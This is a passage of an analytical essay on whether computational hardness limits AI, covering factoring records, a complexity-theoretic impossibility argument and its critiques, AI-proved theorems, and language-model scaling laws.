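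AlphaFold 2 thus gave biologists much of what they had wanted from an intractable calculation, without anyone performing it. It predicted a protein's final shape, but not how the protein folds into that shape. It usually gave a single shape even for proteins that switch between several, and it was less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It also didn't reduce the computation needed for exact quantum simulation. Naam was right about how much computation the exact calculation needs, but wrong to treat that as a measure of how hard the useful part of the problem was.

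### What a slightly better solver gains

Even when a task needs exponential resources, the best solver may be able to solve much larger problems than the next best. Each extra switch on the lock described earlier doubles the number of settings. In eight hours, a person who tries one setting a second can be sure of opening a lock with 14 switches, and a computer that tries a billion a second can be sure of opening one with 44.

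Comparing that computer with its successor gives a different result, because a machine a thousand times faster can handle only ten more switches. *Complexity no Bar to AI* says that better code and specialised hardware can increase the solvable size several times over. That is true when the resources needed grow polynomially. When they grow strictly exponentially, it is true only for small problems, and the same speedup increases the solvable size by a smaller factor each time. So the objection is strong against the idea that AI can't get far ahead of people, but much weaker against the idea that each further improvement will take more resources.

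In many competitive settings, solving slightly larger tasks can bring much larger rewards. A fund that earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about a third more money after 30 years. A shipping firm with a profit margin of a few percent can raise its profit a great deal by cutting its costs by 1% or 2%. A chess program that wins 94% of its games against the world champion wins 99.8% of five-game matches.

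*Complexity no Bar to AI* also compares animal brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. The essay grants that each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have reshaped the planet. The comparison shows that diminishing returns can still have very large consequences. It doesn't show what another hundredfold increase would bring, because nobody has a scale for measuring the difference between a cat and a person.

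The speed of copying software is another reason to doubt that many small effects add up to little. It takes at least 15 years to train a world-class Go player, while a company can copy a Go program onto another computer in minutes. But competitors can copy or buy the same program, so a market lead may not last long enough to compound.

These replies make the five-step argument unconvincing, but they don't give an alternative estimate of what AI will be able to do. The essay concludes that establishing any real limit would require detailed evidence on how computing power turns into capability, and capability into results.

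### Hardness as a guide to AI's limits

Keith Adams, who helped set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, defends the use of complexity theory in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove anything about what a "superintelligence" could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. Hardness does have one, and it applies to every possible program. Adams suggests that people who want to contain AI should base the barriers on hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also expects so many hard problems to occur naturally that they will contain an AI even without such barriers.

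Cryptography is his best evidence. The security of the widely used RSA system rests on the difficulty of factoring, which means recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Multiplying them takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. For the best general method known on ordinary computers, the cost of factoring a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *N*)<sup>2/3</sup>).

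The table shows what this formula implies for numbers of different lengths.

| Length of the number | Cost relative to 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | 7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | about 230 billion |

For six years, the largest RSA challenge number publicly known to have been factored was 829 bits long. That record was broken twice in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with help from the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the calculations used otherwise idle machines.

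The agents made the engineering much easier, but the new record was only about seven times as hard as the old one. Nothing in the account suggests that they changed how the computation needed grows with the length of the number. A 1,024-bit number is roughly 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. The 2,048-bit keys in common use are about a billion times harder to break than those. If an attacker's computing power grew fourfold every year, it would take 15 years to grow a billionfold.

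Factoring is a clear example of a task that needs more computation as it gets harder, because the method is known and difficulty can be measured by the length of the number. The computation this method needs grows more slowly than exponentially. Adding 128 bits to an 896-bit number multiplies the computation by 30, but adding 128 bits to a 1,920-bit number multiplies it by only nine. No one has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and most theorists doubt that it is. A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, using a method that Peter Shor discovered in 1994.

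The comparison with cryptography also overlooks that cryptographic problems are selected to be hard. Cryptographers choose them at random from a family in which nearly every case seems hard, and they discard any family that turns out to have easy cases. NP-hardness alone would not be enough for them, since it guarantees only that some hard cases exist. Problems in biology and business weren't designed to resist solution, so we can't infer from the strength of a cipher that an AI will find them equally hard.

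A hard problem also protects a secret only if there is no way around the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency obtained encrypted information by stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and tampering with hardware during shipping. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about AI, expecting some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence but doubting that this would limit what it could do in the world.

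A reader of that post suggested that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, and that the number of possibilities explodes. The author replied that humans design engines and processors, which evolution did not produce in billions of years of trial and error. The author considers this only weak evidence, and rightly, because people could only have built machines that were feasible to design.

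Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks that AI and other advances provide most of the practical benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Adams is right that some barriers hold against any intelligence, but the ones that have held best, such as codes, are those people built on purpose.

### A theorem about learning to be human

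Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument from complexity theory. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they present what they call a proof that machine learning can't create human-like AI with feasible resources.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and can draw error-free examples from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most a given length that behaves approximately like the humans in the examples.

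The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviours and five of them would be human-like in each situation. Choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat this by a margin of at least 1/*n*<sup>d</sup>, where *n* is the length of a situation's description and *d* is some fixed number, so the margin can shrink as situations become more complex. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that meets the same kind of condition.

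The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which.

Suppose Ingenia had a polynomial-time learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. She would then have a fast method for solving Perfect-vs-Chance. Theorists believe that no such method exists, so they must also reject the idea that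 she has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the resources needed to learn human-like behaviour grow astronomically as situations become more complex. They infer that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They expect careful tests to expose the difference whenever somebody claims success.

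### The assumption about the data

The main objection is that the proof changes the meaning of *D*. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that *D* begins as the distribution of human behaviour but in the proof becomes any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour but fail on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction would not hold.

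The same proof would apply to any learning task. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, the proof would imply that no program can feasibly learn to recognise those images, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring a particular SAT puzzle intractable because SAT in general is NP-complete.

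The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this in outline since the 1980s. Engineers get around this limit by choosing methods whose built-in assumptions suit the data. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet assume that nearby pixels are related.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their ideal conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data makes Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but requiring her method to work on every distribution makes it harder. Nothing shows that her task is easier overall, as the lower-bound claim requires. Van Rooij has also stressed that *D* isn't completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows distributions that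 look nothing like human behaviour, including ones made mostly of strings that no person would write.

The proof might be repaired if people can carry out any algorithm, since their behaviour would then include the output of ciphers, which no learner could predict. Guerzhoy doubts this would help, because people need pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps would have an easier task. If the steps were hidden, failing to predict the result would be no more interesting than failing to guess a secret password.

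The theorem's low standard for success also counts against the conclusion. A program only has to beat chance by a small margin, which is easy on human text. If the behaviour is choosing the next word in an English sentence, a program that always says "the" is right about once in 20 times, far more often than one that picks words at random. Language models do much better than that. They may still differ from people in important ways, as Van Rooij and colleagues maintain, but they meet the theorem's standard.

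Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were computationally intractable, then either P would equal NP or something exponentially unlikely would have happened on Earth. This is a good reply to the claim that no feasible process can create a human-level mind. It is weaker against the theorem itself, because evolution didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour and had billions of years.

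Neither side has shown how hard it is to learn human behaviour from data, and Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved that it's feasible. The theorem also can't support a forecast about the next few decades, because it describes growth as *n* increases without giving actual problem sizes or the resources they would need.

### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics is a natural test of the exponential claim because a computer can quickly check a formal proof, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. For a suitable formal language, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete.

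AI systems nevertheless proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics during 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is 17 million lines long, according to Computational Complexity. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a 2009 conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, which implies that quantum computers have no very large advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson believes the proof because a computer has checked it and human experts have understood it.

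No system could have found these proofs by trying every possible text. The models evidently used structure in these problems that the worst cases lack, much as SAT solvers do with practical problems. The worst-case hardness of theorem proving would have been a very poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

Several of the new theorems are about how much computation a problem needs. In November, Anthropic proved that two classes called VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI also found a proof. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both are also defined for larger tables, but the number of terms grows very quickly with the size of the table. The determinant's minus signs allow many terms to cancel,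 so a program can compute it in polynomial time, but nobody knew whether the same was true of the permanent.

Anthropic proved that any method for computing the permanent of a table with *n* rows using only addition and multiplication needs at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> operations, ignoring a constant in the exponent. Computational Complexity called this the most important result of the year so far in the field. The bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ, so it doesn't prove that the permanent needs exponentially many operations. It also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply.

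Other results sped up familiar calculations and then proved a limit on further improvement. The method students learn for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Google DeepMind reduced the exponent to 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. A month later, OpenAI proved that no method using only the four arithmetic operations can have a smaller exponent. For tables with 10,000 rows, going from 2.37117 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about three in theory, but constant factors may cancel that gain in practice.

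The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a similar history. The usual method takes about *n* log *n* steps. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a very slightly faster one in October. In November, OpenAI settled how few steps are needed in the standard model of such calculations, which allows only simple linear operations. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) gives this minimum as about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a million data points, that is only about four or five times fewer steps than *n* log *n*, ignoring constant factors.

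None of this shows how the resources needed for a proof grow with its difficulty. The companies announced the problems that their models solved, and a list of successes leaves out the resources used on failures. In June, Computational Complexity noted that for each success there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without progress, though some of those may have been solved since.

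Difficulty has no agreed scale either. How long a conjecture stays open depends partly on how many people work on it, and the length of a proof is a poor measure of how hard it was to find. To measure how fast the required computation grows with difficulty, researchers would have to grade a set of problems before any model attempted them, and then count all the computation used, including on problems that remained unsolved.

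Experts' sense of which problems are hard has been unreliable. In June, Fortnow saw a huge gap between the combinatorial conjecture that AI had just disproved and the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved within six months. He still doesn't expect anyone, human or machine, to settle whether P equals NP in his lifetime, and in Computational Complexity he compares setting language models to work on it with asking a large number of cavemen to get to the moon.

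## How training loss falls as compute grows

A language model's skill at predicting text is easy to measure, unlike the difficulty of a theorem. Researchers have trained hundreds of models with different amounts of compute and recorded how well each one did.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was 1/2 and 3.0 if *p* was 1/20. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text.

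Perplexity equals *e*<sup>loss</sup>, so a model with a loss of 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Equal drops in loss divide perplexity by equal factors, and each drop of 0.69 halves it.

The loss can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure what name a novelist will give a new character. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is reducible.

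### The law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages. They then measured each model's loss on pages they had kept out of training. When they plotted loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the best results at each level of compute lay close to a straight line, which is how a power law looks on such a graph. Their formula is

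*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>,

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Tenfold compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so it lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation held while compute grew by a factor of about 100 million. The formula has no irreducible loss in it, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten somewhere before zero.

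One of their results bears on the serial claim. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and roughly as many parameters. With an exponent of 0.05, the shallower model would need about 1.8 times the compute to match the deeper one's loss. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens probably need little serial computation, so this result doesn't show that shallow models would do as well on long reasoning.

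### Ord's paradox

In his essay for Forethought, Ord noted that halving the loss from 6 to 3 on these graphs took about a million times as much compute. The exponent is 0.05, so halving the loss requires multiplying compute by 2<sup>1/0.05</sup>, which is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. When only data or only parameters are limited, the same reduction takes roughly 2¹¹ times the data or 2¹³ times the parameters.

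The paradox in Ord's title is that the industry treated the scaling laws as proof that scaling works, while he thinks the same laws show poor but predictable returns. He thinks early enthusiasts were impressed because companies could still afford to increase compute enormously, and because the result might be worth far more than it cost. He also accepts that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its accuracy.

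The 20th power mentioned in the opening section comes from the same exponent, since Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss.

His arithmetic is correct, but the improvement looks very different when measured in perplexity. As the loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to 20, so the millionfold increase in compute made the model's uncertainty 20 times smaller. Under the 2020 law, halving the perplexity from 20 to 10 takes about 190 times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a millionfold. Halving it again, from 10 to 5, would take about 1,300 times the compute, so returns diminish on this scale too.

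The loss in his example also can't be halved again. That would mean reducing it from 3 to 1.5, and later estimates suggest that no predictor could get that low on ordinary text.

### Subtracting the irreducible loss

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used over 400 models, most of them much larger than those of 2020. They fitted the formula

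*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss caused by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss caused by training on too little text. If a company enlarges only the model, the second term shrinks but the third stays where it was.

The fit gave *E* = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Halving the second term takes 2<sup>1/0.34</sup>, or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the third takes 2<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or 11.9, times as many tokens. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 7.7 × 11.9, or roughly 90, times the compute. This corresponds to a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.15.

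Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the difference to the schedule for reducing the size of updates in the 2020 runs. It was the same for every run regardless of length, so short runs ended with a higher loss than necessary.

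They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, an older model trained with the same amount of compute but with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla's compute budget was about 190 times larger than the largest in their fixed-budget experiments. The result confirmed their advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text despite the long extrapolation, but it was a weaker test of the value of *E*.

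The correction also made training somewhat more serial. Under the 2020 law, the number of updates would have risen by only about 7% for each tenfold increase in compute. If the amount of training text has to grow as fast as the model, the number of updates rises faster unless batches grow too.

### Refits of the same data

The formula has five unknown numbers, and a program must search for the combination that best matches the measured losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 combinations in the 2022 study), improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result. It also gives less weight to runs that lie far from the curve.

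Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in this search. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. Their fit matched these points much better than the original fit did. The original program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them look so small that the search stopped too early. One of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed this.

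The mistake made the published margin of error so narrow that achieving it would have required about 600,000 training runs. It also led the formula to recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula recommends about 20.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit, based on 217 of the smaller runs. The table compares the results. The last column shows the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss, or the whole loss in the first row, where the formula treats all of it as reducible.

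| Fit | Irreducible loss | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times |
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 | about 90 times |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 | about 49 times |
| 2026 refit | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.20 | about 33 times |

Each new fit has a higher irreducible loss and a higher exponent. The two rise together because, if more of the loss is irreducible, the same measurements imply that compute removes the rest faster.

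Ord points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Under the 2020 law, an increase that large lowers the loss by 19%. Under the 2024 refit, it removes just over half of the reducible loss, provided the company divides the compute well between parameters and text. The second figure better matches the clear improvement people noticed from one model to the next.

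The fitted formulas agree within the range of the data but diverge when extrapolated to larger runs. For a run of 10²¹ FLOP, the last three formulas predict losses within 0.02 of one another. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they predict 1.84, 1.91 and 1.97, and their estimates of the remaining reducible loss range from 0.07 to 0.14. Small runs can't show precisely where the curve will level off, so we can't tell from these experiments how much further the loss of today's largest models can fall.

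### Why the curve bends

Ord noticed that the 2022 curve of loss against compute flattens slightly on logarithmic axes, where a power law would be a straight line. Each further reduction in loss therefore takes more compute than a power law predicts. He concluded that the newer results make the outlook worse, because the compute needed grows faster than polynomially.

An irreducible loss produces this bend. The table applies the 2024 refit to runs of different sizes. The last column shows the exponent calculated from the total loss over the preceding hundredfold increase in compute.

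| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.11 | 2.93 | |
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.31 | 0.052 |
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 2.03 | 0.027 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.013 |

The reducible loss falls by the same proportion in every row, but the apparent exponent halves each time because the irreducible loss, *E*, makes up a growing share of the total. The first value in the last column is close to 0.05 and covers roughly the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Their exponent may therefore be small largely because their fit left out *E*, although they used different text and tokens.

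As the total loss approaches *E*, the compute needed for the next reduction grows without limit. Ord is right that no power law describes this, but the same would be true of any method of prediction, including a perfect one. Similarly, no amount of training would let a person guess fair coin tosses correctly 51% of the time in the long run. At 10²¹ FLOP, 49 times the compute lowers the total loss by about 11%, whereas the 2020 law predicted 18%, so the bend doesn't support the optimistic reading of that law.

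Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size also follows a curve, growing more slowly at large budgets than at small ones, and left this related effect for later work. The bend in the loss curve may have more than one cause. *E* explains most of it in the 2024 refit, since that formula was noticeably wrong for only five runs, whose models were trained on very little text for their size.

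### Are the returns unsustainable?

The physicists Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) revived Ord's complaint in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. They take the usual exponents to be between 0.05 and 0.10. Even at 0.10, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. They call this energy use unsustainable and would prefer research on models that incorporate knowledge of physics.

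They compare training with numerical methods for solving equations. A typical grid method has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes only 1.4 times as many grid points. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer from random samples, have an exponent of 1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Scientists already consider that slow. They also expect the error of a sound method to approach zero as resources grow.

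Critics had replied that the exponents look small only because the formula leaves out the irreducible loss. In response, Succi and colleagues use an exponent of 1/3 for the reducible loss and calculate when the irreducible loss, which they call the pedestal, begins to dominate the total. If the pedestal is 1% of the loss at the smallest scale, it begins to dominate once the model or dataset is about a million times larger. In practice the pedestal is a much larger share, so it dominates sooner. They conclude that the higher exponent is irrelevant to large models.

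The calculation is right, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A perfect predictor of text would have an exponent of zero by this measure, because its loss couldn't fall any further. A small exponent for the total loss can therefore mean either that further improvement takes much more compute or that little is left to improve. The natural counterpart of a numerical error is the gap between the total loss and the irreducible loss, and this gap does approach zero in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

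Measured that way, training is still slow by the standards of numerical work. Halving the distance takes 33 to 90 times the compute, compared with four times for Monte Carlo. Whether this is unsustainable depends on how much energy each halving uses and what it is worth, neither of which Succi and colleagues estimate.

### Why the curves are smooth and the exponents small

The best-known explanations are based on the structure of the data. One, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, starts from the number of independent ways the data can vary, called the intrinsic dimension, *d*. Succi and colleagues set out the argument. Suppose a model learns by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cubes and using a simple approximation within each. Halving the width of the cubes requires 2<sup>*d*</sup> times as many. If the approximation is a sloping plane and the pattern is smooth, halving the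 width cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. With *N* cubes, the loss then falls as *N*<sup>−4/*d*</sup>. The curve is smooth because each extra cube reduces the loss a little, and the exponent is small because *d* is large.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could set the dimension themselves, and the exponents followed the prediction. The match is much looser for language. Succi and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of language at about 100, which gives an exponent of 0.04. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.076 for parameters, and the fits that subtract the irreducible loss give about 0.35. Both values are consistent with the theory, because 4/*d* is only a lower bound, but a bound nearly nine times smaller than 0.35 explains little. Because it is only a lower bound, Succi and colleagues also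 can't conclude that any dataset with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. They add that rough, irregular data should make the exponent smaller, by analogy with turbulence in fluids, but they don't measure how rough language is.

According to another explanation, models learn many separate patterns, starting with the most common. Beren (2026) argues in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* that natural datasets contain ever rarer features whose frequencies follow a power law, and that the scaling laws reflect this structure more than the design of the network. A model learns early that a capital letter usually follows a full stop, and much later how a particular chess opening continues. If the *k*th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*<sup>1 + *a*</sup>, a model that has learned the first *n* patterns has a remaining loss proportional to 1/*n*<sup>*a*</sup>.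 If *a* is 1/3, halving the remaining loss takes eight times as many patterns, because each new one is rarer than the last and so helps less often. A model may learn each pattern quite suddenly, but the total loss still falls smoothly because it combines thousands of small drops.

Eric Michaud and colleagues tested this idea in 2023. They gave small networks a mixture of artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task abruptly, while the overall loss fell smoothly. They also grouped a language model's predictions by the skill each seemed to rely on. They found, tentatively, that the frequencies of these groups roughly followed a power law with about the expected exponent.

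The theory also predicts that if a model must see a pattern a fixed number of times to learn it, the exponent for data should be *a*/(1 + *a*), which is smaller than the exponent *a* for parameters. With *a* = 0.34, the data exponent should be about 0.25. Refits of the 2022 runs gave 0.37 and 0.46. The original fit gave 0.28, which was closer to the prediction partly because its search stopped too early. The simplest version of the theory doesn't fit the corrected numbers, though models may still learn common patterns first.

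Neither explanation is well enough established to rule out better exponents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep-learning theory, treats a scaling law as an empirical fit to particular conditions, since the exponent can differ under others. If the exponent comes from the data, a company might change it by choosing different data.

### Reports of a wall

A wall would be a point above the irreducible loss where more compute stops lowering the loss. Many people thought the industry had reached one in late 2024. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Orion, the large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, had also disappointed some of the company's employees.

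The companies' own figures show that loss has fallen with newer models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that loss on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 therefore predicted text better than its predecessors, as a larger model should. People were disappointed with its usefulness, which loss doesn't measure.

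After that, OpenAI stopped making its models bigger for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to improve a model. If loss stops falling while compute isn't growing, that isn't evidence that more compute would fail to lower it.

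Anthropic's figures show a similar pause and recovery. According to 机器之心, three successive Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 each had a loss of 0.279. The loss fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model that November. Anthropic's loss was measured on different text than OpenAI's, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly.

Neither company plotted its losses against compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, so better methods and data must account for part of the fall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the loss per token even if the model hasn't changed. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, but thezvi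 doubts it.

There is good evidence that the loss was still falling at the end of 2026, but the controlled evidence about compute comes from far smaller runs. The largest fixed compute budget that Hoffmann and colleagues tested was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the largest known training run. Nothing in the measured range suggests that the loss will stop falling. Beyond that range, OpenAI expects apparent progress to slow as its models approach the irreducible loss of its test data, but it says it doesn't know what that loss is.

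### A power law or an exponential?

Strictly speaking, the compute needed to reach a lower loss grows polynomially rather than exponentially. Under the 2024 refit, it grows as about (1/*x*)<sup>5.6</sup>, where *x* is the distance from the irreducible loss. That exponent is high, though far below Ord's 20.

Every power law, including this one, looks exponential when counted in halvings, because each halving multiplies the resources needed by a constant factor. Here the factor is 49, so two halvings take about 2,400 times the compute and three take about 117,000 times. Monte Carlo methods need four times as many samples for each halving of the error, and nobody infers from this that the problems they solve are intractable.

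Each halving is difficult in practice because it requires a large increase in compute. A company that increases its training compute fivefold every year needs about two and a half years for each halving if its methods stay the same. Whether a halving is worth the wait depends on what a model with a lower loss can do, which the loss doesn't measure.

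## How measured capability grows with compute

Researchers judge what a model can do by its test scores, game ratings and the length of the tasks it completes. Some of these measures rise in a straight line when plotted against compute, while others curve upwards or flatten out. The shape often depends more on the scale used for the measure than on the model.

### Three curves from the same chess games

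Writing for Princeton CITP, Felten described a steady rise in chess ratings that lasted over 30 years, while computing power grew by about 60% a year. But the Elo rating scale is itself logarithmic. A program rated *d* points above its opponent should average 10<sup>*d*/400</sup> points for every point the opponent scores, so a 400-point lead means a ratio of ten to one.

Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. The true figure varies between programs, but 60 is convenient because 10<sup>60/400</sup> is almost exactly the square root of 2. The table compares a program on faster and faster computers with the same program on the original computer.

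| Computing power | Rating gain | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 times | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 16 times | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 times | 360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 256 times | 480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,024 times | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The rating grows logarithmically with computing power. The odds of winning follow a power law, growing as the square root of computing power. The expected score levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments with the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four found the same relation between ratings and training compute.

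The column that matters depends on the program's purpose. A stronger engine is no help to someone who only wants to beat the world champion, because an engine on a cheap smartphone can already do that. In a tournament against other engines, every extra rating point still helps.

Felten's chart doesn't show how much each doubling of computing power improved computer chess, because chess algorithms improved about as fast as the hardware. If better algorithms contributed half the improvement, crediting all of it to hardware would make the effect of each doubling look twice as large as it was.

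### Why test scores flatten

In *The Scaling Series*, Ord calls the straight line in OpenAI's o1 chart poor scaling, typical of brute force. The gains do require large increases in compute, but the chess table shows that a straight line on one scale can be a power law on another. The line also can't continue for long, because a model that scores 70% and gains ten points with each tenfold increase in compute reaches 100% after three increases.

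Scores on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, show how gains slow near a test's maximum. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

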